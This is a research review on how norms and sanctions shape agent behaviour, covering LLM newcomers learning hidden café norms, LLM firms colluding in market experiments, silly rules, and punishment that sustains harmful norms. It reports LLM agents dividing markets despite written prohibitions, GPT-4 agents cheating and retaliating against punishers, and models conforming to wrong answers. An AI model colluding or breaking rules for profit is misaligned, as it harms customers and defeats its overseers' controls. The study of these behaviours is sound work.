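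Castelfranchi's theory, however, also assumes that the agent has the goal of respecting norms for their own sake, which EMIL-A does not supply. Under EMIL-A's adoption rule, an agent takes on another's goal only if it believes that doing so will help it achieve a goal it already has. An agent that wants only to keep its charging place would recognise the dispatcher's order but not adopt it. The designer would have to give it a further goal, such as respecting the dispatcher, or find a way to instil one. Castelfranchi thinks people use punishment to instil such goals, and notes the paradox that they punish others to teach them to obey for reasons other than avoiding punishment.

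## What stating a rule does to language-model agents

In the theory of normative beliefs, an agent may break a rule either because it has not recognised the rule or because it has recognised it and decided to do something else. Two experiments from 2026 come close to separating these failures in language-model agents. In the first, agents benefit from following a norm but have to discover what it is. In the second, they can read the rule in their instructions but earn more by breaking it.

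### A newcomer among agents with a hidden norm

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, put a newcomer into a simulated community that follows an unstated norm. The newcomer moves around a grid representing a café, together with five to nine other agents. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a door. Each agent wears one of three shirt colours, which matter under some of the norms. There are 50 norms in four families:

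- Access norms (12) restrict where agents may go. Under one of them, nobody may leave by the bottom door.
- Procedure norms (11) restrict how or when an agent may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) set the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag or a staircase.
- Allocation norms (11) share out places. One of them sends orange agents to the left door, green agents to the bottom door and blue agents to the right door.

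The norms are arbitrary, so a model is unlikely to know them from its training text. An agent can always break the norm, but it then loses 20 points and is marked for one step with a red cross that the other agents can see. Reaching a goal earns 10 points, and each step subtracts 0.1. A test lasts at most 100 steps, so a shortcut can save at most 10 points. An agent that knows the norm therefore never gains by breaking it.

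The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café, recording its current belief about the norm. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer may see that agent sanctioned. The experimenters then freeze the newcomer's belief and test the newcomer in three new episodes in the café and three in another setting, such as a bank or a library. They design each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The main measure, joint success, requires the newcomer to reach both goals without any violation, so it cannot succeed by standing still.

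| Agent (tests in the café) | Goals reached | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Planning program that ignores the norm | 100% | 0% |

When the experimenters told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success more than doubled, and it failed only about one test in eleven. Most of its earlier failures therefore came from not knowing the norm. The improvement was largest for queues, where joint success rose from 20.8% to 91.7%. Claude Opus 5 was much better at working out queues (66.7%) but scored only 30.3% on allocation norms. In unfamiliar settings, its overall score fell only slightly, to 51.3%. Four smaller models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café.

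Li and colleagues also tested 50 people on half of the norms. The best performance on each norm averaged 88% across the norms tested. This shows that people can learn these norms, but it doesn't measure how well a typical person would do.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

A sanction shows that a move was forbidden, whoever made it. A move that brings no sanction was allowed, which rules out any belief that it was forbidden. Far more of the evidence comes from unsanctioned moves, because most of the other agents always follow the norm.

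A newcomer model's beliefs about the norm improved most after its own violations, less after violations by others, and hardly at all after others complied. Li and colleagues measured this by having GPT-5.6 Sol score how well each belief matched the true norm, and human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of its scores. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. Other agents made 173 such moves over the next 56 steps without any sanction, but the model kept its belief until it was sanctioned itself. Human participants mostly said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

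The set-up may explain part of this gap. The prompt described the newcomer's own sanctions in words, whereas other agents' sanctions appeared as red crosses in an image. This difference would not explain why the models learned so little from unpunished moves, since the prompt also listed the other agents' positions in words.

The newcomers did most of their learning in the first 50 steps, but they kept breaking norms after that. Their final beliefs also included much that was wrong or irrelevant. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 stated, 43% had no basis in the true norm, and another 29% only repeated its instructions. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. Such additions need not lower joint success, because an agent that avoids too much can still reach its goals. Joint success is therefore a better test of compliance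 than of understanding.

In another experiment, newcomers could not separate a norm from the habits that accompanied it. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joined a debate about difficult exam questions. The other agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". Otherwise they answered "No response." Following the norm would have helped the newcomer answer more questions correctly, but a memory of earlier debates was not enough for it to learn the norm, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. A component that edited its messages to fit the norm helped, though how much depended on the norm and the model. When the other agents also had irrelevant habits, such as using a particular symbol, newcomers copied those too, and they kept doing so when copying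 carried a penalty.

GPT-5.6 Sol was less easily misled in the café. Li and colleagues took eight norms that it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an additional, irrelevant habit. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight norms. The difference may be due to the models, but the sanctions also differ. A red cross appears immediately after a single move, while a refusal to answer could be a response to anything in a long message.

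### Penalties and training

A penalty gives an agent a reason to obey without specifying what it should do. Li and colleagues trained simple neural networks by reinforcement learning for a million steps, using one network for each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, networks of the simpler design reached every goal in the café but had a joint success rate of 6.7%. With penalties, joint success was 8.0%, and the share of goals reached fell to 10.7%. The networks trained with penalties spent more than half of their steps waiting, which is a safe choice for an agent that cannot tell which moves are forbidden.

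The experimenters also tried to teach a small language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, how to learn norms in general. They trained it on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. In one exercise, the model had to pick the true norm from a list after reading a record of events. In others, it had to choose a permitted action or judge whether another agent's move broke the norm.

On unseen norms, the model's accuracy rose from 17% to 47% at picking the norm and from 53% to 80% at judging moves. In the full test, however, joint success rose from 0% to at most 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). The model did best after training on both choosing actions and judging moves, but its beliefs still hardly changed when it watched others. Each exercise consisted of one question about evidence already in the prompt, whereas in the full test the model had to keep revising a belief as it acted. Larger models might benefit more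 from such training.

### A market where breaking the rule pays

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a rule that agents could read but had an incentive to break. Two language-model agents each ran a firm in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce rather than what to charge, and prices fall as total output rises.

The experiment was an attempt to replicate a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which costs and prices give the firms an incentive to collude. The firms can make two products, A and B, and the price of each is 100 minus half the total quantity produced. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while firm 2 can make A for 50 and B for 40. Each firm can produce up to 100 units per round.

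In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to make and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444. If the firms divide the market, with each making 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, customers pay a higher price of 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

Dividing the market is a form of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. If firm 1 also makes 20 units of B, it earns 2,000 and firm 2 earns only 1,200. If both firms enter each other's market this way, each earns 1,400. But the firms meet repeatedly, and a firm that expects retaliation may prefer to stay out of the other's market.

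Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured market division by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared shares of a product's output. It is 0.5 if two firms have equal shares and 1 if one firm makes all of the product. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products, from 0 for an even split to 1 for a single product. They compared both measures with their values in the Nash equilibrium and sorted each run into a collusion tier.

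| Tier | Specialisation above equilibrium | Concentration above equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no evidence | none | none |
| 1: mild | up to 25% | up to 15% |
| 2: moderate | more than 25% | more than 15% |
| 3: strong | more than 75% | more than 50% |
| 4: severe | more than 150% | more than 80% |

From tier 2 upwards, exceeding either threshold is enough to reach a tier. Somewhat lower values also count as strong or severe if both measures are high. In the example, complete division raises specialisation by 267% and concentration by 86%, so it is severe on both measures.

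The tiers do not measure prices, however. Lin and colleagues found that firms often settled on a split of about 80 to 5. If each firm makes 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other, the price is 57.5. This would still count as severe collusion, although customers would pay less than in the equilibrium.

### A prohibition and a system of penalties

Each agent's prompt included an instruction to maximise its firm's long-run profit, up to 30 rounds of market history and the agent's own notes. The agents could not message each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions.

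The first condition had no rule. In the second, the prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production to raise prices. It explained that these practices harm consumers and warned that the agents' decisions might be monitored, but violations had no consequences. It also instructed the agents to keep maximising their own firm's profit.

The third condition replaced this text with a public system of monitoring and penalties. A program checked each firm's output for signs of collusion. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and in persistent cases suspended the firm from the market. Every round, the agents received a notice with both firms' status and advice on how to return to good standing. Except during a suspension, they could still choose any quantities.

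As with other sanctions, the expected penalty must at least equal the gain from breaking the rule. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm about 356 more than the equilibrium. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so the chance of a fine must be at least 56%. With a 100% fine, a 20% chance is enough.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 90 | 90 | 90 |
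| Mean collusion tier | 3.100 | 3.022 | 1.822 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The prohibition made little difference on average, but its effect varied between models. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran Grok-4 Fast, and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran GPT-5 Mini. Each pairing had 15 runs per condition, so some of this variation may be chance. Monitoring and penalties lowered the mean tier in all six model pairings that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested.

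The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself. The program warned, fined or suspended at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs, and imposed 427 fines in total. Much of the improvement probably came after agents received a warning or a fine. The newcomers in the café similarly learned mainly from their own violations.

### Ignorance and incentives

The results of the two experiments are compatible, although they give opposite impressions of what stating a rule does. In the café, obeying the norm takes an agent at most a few extra steps, while breaking it loses 20 points. The main obstacle to obeying is not knowing the norm, and telling the agent the norm removes that obstacle. In the market, the agents can read the prohibition, but they still have an incentive to collude because dividing the market remains more profitable than competing.

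Neither experiment fully isolates the effect of stating a rule. In the café, GPT-5.6 Sol still faced a penalty for breaking the norm when it knew what the norm was, so it might not have followed the same norm without a penalty. The market experiment also used different and generally smaller models. The newcomer's neighbours in the café were scripted programs that followed a fixed norm, whereas each firm in the market faced another language model that responded to its actions.

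The agents in the market may not have fully understood the prohibition either. It banned specialising in a way that leaves a product to the other firm, but did not specify how much specialisation was too much, and even in the equilibrium each firm makes more of its cheaper product. The notices in the third condition were more helpful because they listed the patterns under scrutiny and advised firms to "diversify across commodities". An agent could have followed this advice without caring about the fines, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the penalties and how much from the information. Separating the two effects would require testing notices and fines in separate conditions.

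*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested something close to fines without notices. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. In one condition, the prompt included a warning that a regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. In another, the program subtracted a penalty from the firms' profits when prices stayed high, without telling the agents. The table shows the results for the version of the prompt that led to the highest prices. An index of 0 is the Nash equilibrium price, and 1 is the monopoly price.

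| Condition | Price index | Runs above the equilibrium price |
|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning only | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |

Changing the payoffs seems to be enough to bring prices down. The hidden penalty lowered them even though the agents did not know there was a rule, so it cannot have worked by creating an obligation. Garra also searched the agents' notes and found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The warning helped too, but it mentioned penalties, so the agents may have responded to the threat rather than to the rule. Seven runs per condition with a single model are too few to be sure that the hidden penalty works better than the warning.

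In both market experiments, the rule or penalty was in place from the first round. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that agents already colluding can continue to do so after the incentive disappears and a new partner arrives. A penalty introduced after collusion has begun might therefore achieve less.

### When an instruction was enough

The model that did worse under the written prohibition had the opposite result in another experiment. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had pairs of GPT-5-mini agents set prices for a product that cost $1 to make. Agents with a long-term profit goal charged an average of $2.31, which was 57% above the competitive level. When the prompt also told them to avoid collusion, without saying how, they charged $1.04, or 29% below that level. Each condition had only five runs, but prices varied little between runs.

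Here the instruction worked without any penalty, and it lowered prices further than a concern for profit would justify. At $1.04, either firm could have earned more by raising its price, whether or not the other did the same. The agents either gave up profit to follow the instruction or misjudged what competition required. The second explanation is plausible because agents told to pursue only short-term profit, with no instruction about collusion, charged almost the same price, $1.05. The instruction may have made the agents behave as if future rounds did not matter.

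The two studies may also differ because one rule is easier to follow. An agent that sets prices can avoid collusion by charging less. In the Cournot market, an agent might respond to the ban on restricting output by making more of its cheaper product. This would lower the price but also make the firm more specialised, which could put the run in a higher collusion tier. Average total profits were about 4% lower under the prohibition than with no rule, which fits this explanation but does not establish it.

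Keppo and colleagues caution that firms may have no incentive to give their agents such an instruction, and that a regulator may be unable to check whether they have. A firm may profit by leaving the rule out of the prompt, even if its agent would obey it.

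## Punishment can uphold harmful and pointless norms

The penalties in the market experiments supported a rule that protects customers, but penalties can also support one that protects nobody. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, made this point in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. As Anagnou and Salge summarise it, punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever its other consequences.

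This works only if agents also punish those who fail to punish. Otherwise, as Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, the second-order free riders described earlier can exploit the punishers.

### A useless act that is everyone's best choice

Suppose five robots share a yard. Driving a lap of the yard uses 2 units of energy and achieves nothing. Any robot can spend 1 unit to take 3 units from another. The robots follow two rules:

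- Drive a lap every morning.
- Punish any robot that breaks either of these rules, even if you have broken one yourself.

A robot that skips its lap saves 2 units, but the other four punish it and it loses 12. Another robot that doesn't punish it saves 1 unit but also loses 12, because it has broken the second rule. The same is true of a robot that doesn't punish the non-punisher, and so on.

Each robot therefore does best to drive its lap as long as the others follow the rules. Since nobody skips, nobody has to spend energy on punishment. But every robot would be 2 units better off if they all stopped driving laps and punishing, so the lap norm is Pareto-inferior. Stopping together would also be an equilibrium, because a robot that drove a lap alone would gain nothing from it. Under the lap norm, however, no robot can gain by skipping its lap alone, because it would lose 3 units to save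 2 even if only one other robot still punished.

In a group of n agents where each penalty takes p units from the punished agent, the rules can sustain any act that takes less than (n − 1) × p units from the agent performing it. With a penalty of 3 units, the limit is 12 units for five robots and 147 for fifty. The limit doesn't depend on whether the act is useful, so the rules could equally sustain a norm of damaging one another's parcels.

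The calculation shows that such a norm can last, but not how a group would acquire it. According to Boyd and Richerson, the norm a group acquires depends on historical accident, so different groups end up enforcing different customs. Groups with better customs may then displace the others. A designer who runs a single population of agents cannot rely on this process, because no other group exists to displace that population.

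### When pointless rules help

Many human rules have no obvious use. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if one agent's obedience brings no direct material benefit to any other. The term describes only material effects, since such rules can mean a great deal to the people who follow them. The paper gives the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips in one season, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They use only dark feathers and mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright ones.

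Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that silly rules help people judge whether their group will enforce its important rules. In their model, some of a group's 100 agents always punish violations and the rest never do. Agents meet in pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider then obeys a rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise. The victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 if the outsider breaks it, but gets 0 either way if the rule is silly. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction by signaling that they will punish. Any agent can leave the group for good and get 0 from then on.

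Leaving signalling costs aside, membership is worthwhile only if more than half of the agents are punishers. Agents don't know this share, so they have to estimate it from the bystanders they meet. Silly rules give them extra interactions in which to observe bystanders without risking a loss of 1.

Suppose an agent believes that 60% of the group are punishers. If this belief carries as much weight as 50 observations, meeting one non-punisher lowers the estimate only to 59%. If it carries the weight of two observations, the estimate falls to 40%, and the agent may leave a group worth staying in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated three situations.

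| Actual share of punishers | Agents' initial belief | Effect of adding many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60%, firmly held | Groups shrink and collapse more often, unless signalling is very cheap |
| 60% | 60%, weakly held | More groups survive if signalling is cheap |
| 40% | 60%, weakly held | Groups collapse sooner if signalling is cheap |

In the second situation, with nine silly interactions for every important one, about three-quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps and kept about half their members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. In the third situation, a quick collapse is good for the agents because belonging to the group now leaves them worse off.

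Losses from signalling can easily outweigh these benefits. An agent is the victim in half of its interactions, so when 60% of agents are punishers, it gains 0.1 on average from an important interaction. If each signal reduces a punisher's payoff by 0.02 and there are nine silly interactions for every important one, the punisher loses 0.2 per important interaction, twice what it gains. If each signal reduces its payoff by 0.0005, it loses only 0.005. Silly rules therefore help when these losses are small and agents are unsure how well the group enforces its rules. If agents already know how well the rules are enforced, silly rules only reduce their payoffs.

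The model also assumes that the same agents enforce both kinds of rule. If people punished breaches of a dress code but ignored theft, watching them enforce the dress code would give a false sense of security.

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI system that learns rules by observation and considers all enforced rules equally important will cut back on all of them when it cannot follow every one, although it would do better to give up the silly ones first. The researchers leave open whether many machines ignoring silly rules would make it harder for people to tell how well their group enforces its norms.

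### Practice at punishing

Silly rules can also help agents learn how to punish. In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train agents to gather berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every berry it ate was worth only 1 point. Agents could also fire a beam at one another, which took 35 points from the target and 20 from the agent that fired.

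The experiment had three conditions. The first had no taboos. In the second, the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate it changed to a colour that only the other agents could see. An agent that fired at one marked in this way earned 15 points instead of losing 20. In the third, one harmless berry was also taboo.

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after they ate it. With one taboo, they first became good at hitting marked agents and then learned to avoid the berry that got them hit. Adding the second taboo led to more violations and more punishment early on, but agents later ate fewer taboo berries in total, even though twice as many colours were taboo. They also spent less time poisoned.

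Köster and colleagues explain this by the different skills needed to enforce a taboo and to obey it. Chasing and hitting a violator is much the same whatever the rule, so practice on the silly taboo also improves enforcement of the important one. To obey a taboo, an agent has to learn which berry is forbidden. Consistent with this explanation, populations that punished more in early training tended to spend less time poisoned later (correlation of −0.79 with one taboo and −0.50 with two). With only 15 populations in each condition, the second correlation could be due to chance.

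The silly taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. Even a correctly aimed punishment lowers that total by 20 points, so enforcing the silly taboo is wasteful once agents have learned to enforce the useful rule. In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), the benefit tended to be larger with more agents, more colours of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though it did not rise steadily. More colours and longer delays make it harder for agents to identify the poison alone.

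These agents had an easier task than the robots in the yard. The experimenters rewarded them for punishing, so they needed no second rule against leniency. The experimenters also chose the taboos, so the study shows how a silly rule can be useful but not how a group would adopt one.

### Enforcing a norm that almost nobody wants

Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, modelled how a norm can spread through a population that privately rejects it. The title refers to Hans Christian Andersen's story in which people admire an emperor's non-existent clothes for fear of seeming stupid. Centola and colleagues suggest that people who only pretend to support a norm worry about being found out, so they pressure others to comply in order to appear sincere themselves. They cite a study of college students who were less comfortable with drinking than they thought their peers were.

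The model has 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few true believers always follow the norm, and they enforce it by putting pressure on their neighbours if enough of those neighbours break it. The others are sceptics, who start out breaking the norm. Each sceptic has a strength of conviction S between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on a sceptic is the share of its neighbours who enforce the norm minus the share who enforce the opposite. A sceptic follows the norm if this pressure exceeds S, and also enforces it if the pressure exceeds S + 0.125.

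Suppose three of a sceptic's eight neighbours enforce the norm and none opposes it. The pressure is 0.375, which is enough to make nearly all sceptics comply and about two-thirds of them also enforce the norm. These new enforcers add to the pressure on their own neighbours, and the norm spreads. When everyone around the true believers complies, the believers stop enforcing the norm, but the sceptics keep enforcing it.

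Five true believers among 995 sceptics could start this process if they were next to one another, but not if they were scattered. They also failed when every agent could observe the whole population, because five enforcers among 1,000 agents create a pressure of only about 0.005. Universal enforcement would be stable in that population too, but the agents cannot reach it if nobody enforces the norm at the start.

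In some conditions, 500 believers produced less compliance than five, because believers who see mostly compliance around them have little reason to enforce the norm. In another version, sceptics who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it. They then had no insincerity to hide, so they stopped enforcing it, which relieved the pressure on the others. The norm collapsed, and two-thirds of the population ended up breaking it.

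Links to distant agents made the norm less likely to spread. Replacing more than about 1% of the links between neighbours with random links weakened its spread, and replacing more than 10% prevented it. Random links reduce the overlap between neighbourhoods, so a cluster of enforcers can put less pressure on any one agent outside it. A designer might therefore protect a population from unwanted norms by letting agents observe more than their immediate surroundings.

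All of this assumes that pressure makes sceptics enforce a norm they dislike. The model builds this assumption into a formula rather than deriving it from what the agents stand to gain. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no empirical studies that clearly favour this mechanism over the alternatives.

*Peer Punishment Promotes Enforcement of Bad Social Norms* (Abbink et al., 2017) gives more direct evidence, from experiments with people, that punishment can support a harmful norm. In its public goods game, contributing lowered the payoffs of both the contributor and the group, yet people contributed more when they could punish one another. In a second experiment, most people judged it socially inappropriate not to contribute, even though not contributing was best for everyone. They may have carried over a norm from everyday situations in which contributing helps.

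### Language models that punished the punishers

In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) gave seven GPT-4 agents a choice between taking a test honestly, for an average of 50 points, and cheating, for an average of 80. The agents learned who had cheated and then discussed the results. During the discussion, any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. A single punishment leaves a cheater with −10 on average. But if another agent retaliates, an honest punisher ends up with −60 on average.

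The experimenters ran ten groups in which the prompt rated every agent's boldness and vengefulness at 5 to 7 out of 7. In the two runs mentioned earlier, cheaters punished the punishers. In two other runs, an honest agent punished a cheater, and another cheater retaliated. The agents' explanations showed that they were protecting others who used the same strategy. In two more runs, nobody punished anyone.

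Horiguchi and colleagues describe punishing the punishers as a type of metanorm. Axelrod's metanorm does the reverse, punishing those who fail to punish cheaters. The agents may just have been acting out the personalities in their prompts, since punishment was rare in groups with low boldness or low vengefulness. In a separate experiment, agents started with random traits and the higher scorers left more copies of themselves. Moderately vengeful agents then punished cheaters and eliminated cheating.

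### Worse for whom?

Cheating in this game takes nothing from the other agents. If all seven cheat and nobody punishes, they average 80 points each instead of 50. A norm against punishing cheaters can therefore benefit every agent in the game. If the test were real, cheating would harm people outside it, such as an employer who relied on the results.

The pricing algorithms described earlier, which Calvano and colleagues studied in 2020, raise the same problem. Their price wars protect the sellers' profits over time. Customers benefit from the low prices during a war and lose when it ends.

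Suppose a product costs 4 to make. At a competitive price of 5, two sellers together sell 100 units and make a profit of 100. At a price of 8, they sell 80 units and make a profit of 320. If they share the profits equally, the competitive price is Pareto-inferior for the sellers. If we also count customers, neither price is Pareto-inferior to the other, because switching from one to the other hurts either the sellers or the customers.

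Everyone would be better off with a lower price if buyers compensated the sellers. The buyers of the 80 units would save 240 and the sellers would lose 220, so these buyers could pay the sellers 230 and both sides would gain 10. The buyers of the other 20 units would gain as well. The high price is therefore Pareto-inferior if such a payment is feasible, but in most markets nobody can arrange one. The usual case against collusion thus depends on giving weight to customers' losses, not just on the Pareto standard.

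### Three tests for a norm

Anyone who wants to end a harmful pattern needs to know what keeps it going. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests:

- **Regularity:** Do the agents become more alike in what they do?
- **Social maintenance:** Does the pattern disappear when agents can no longer affect one another's stakes? A stake is anything an agent acts as if it cares about, such as points or energy.
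- **Multiple equilibria:** Does the system settle on different patterns when an experimenter runs it many times under similar conditions?

Animals that all drink at the only water source in a dry landscape pass the first test but fail the second, because they would drink there whatever the others did. Sharecropping contracts illustrate the third test. In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, nearly everyone within a village divided the harvest on the same terms, but the terms differed even between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings.

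A pattern that persists in the second test may still be a norm if the same community maintained it earlier, because people can internalise a norm and keep following it after enforcement stops.

The robots' laps pass all three tests. If the robots could not take energy from one another, none would have reason to drive a lap, and a similar group might have settled on no laps. The pricing algorithms pass the third test because their prices differed from run to run.

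The second test can be hard to apply, as the cheating language models show. Cheating earns 30 points more, so the agents would still have reason to cheat if the experimenters removed the punishment command. This means that cheating does not depend on punishment. The possible norm is a norm against punishing cheaters, and to test it, the experimenters would have to let agents punish cheaters while preventing retaliation.

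Agents can enforce a norm that fails the third test. In the berry experiment, the experimenters fixed the taboos, so repeated runs could not produce different ones, but the agents themselves punished violations.

Some patterns persist without sanctions. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge discuss, language models often abandoned a correct answer after reading that every other participant had given the same wrong one. The other participants were lines of text that could not reward or punish the model. Anagnou and Salge think the models inherited this conformity from human writing. Blocking sanctions would not remove it, but further training might, since models trained to follow instructions conformed less.

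### A wasteful race without a norm

The high-speed trading firms described earlier are also stuck in a Pareto-inferior outcome. Suppose two firms compete for profits of 10 a year. They split the profits equally if they are equally fast. Otherwise, the faster firm takes everything. Fast equipment costs 3.

| | B stays slow | B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| A stays slow | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| A buys speed | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

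This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms end up with 2 instead of 5. Anagnou and Salge use a 2015 study by the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim, which found that the real race raises the speed a firm needs to exploit opportunities for profit but does not eliminate those opportunities.

The race passes the first two tests. All firms move towards higher speeds, and they would stop investing in speed if no rivals affected their profits. The race fails the third test because every market of this design moves towards the fastest speed that technology allows. Anagnou and Salge call this "social scaffolding", meaning that the agents influence one another but the structure of their interaction fixes the outcome.

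The robots could end their wasteful laps by all stopping at the same time. A public announcement might be enough if each robot believed that the others would stop both driving and punishing, and afterwards none would have reason to start again. The trading firms cannot end their race this way, because if both agreed to stay slow, each could raise its profit from 5 to 7 by breaking the agreement. Taking away their means of punishing each other would not help either, because they are not using any.

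The race will end only if the payoffs change. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval and processes them together, so arriving a few milliseconds earlier rarely matters. In the example, each firm would then earn 5 without fast equipment and 2 with it. A fine of more than 2 for buying fast equipment would also end the race.

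Sellers that use pricing algorithms would have more reason to cut prices if their rivals could not retaliate. But it is hard to hide a price cut from rivals while customers can still see it. A regulator may therefore have to penalise the high prices themselves, as in Garra's experiment with hidden penalties.
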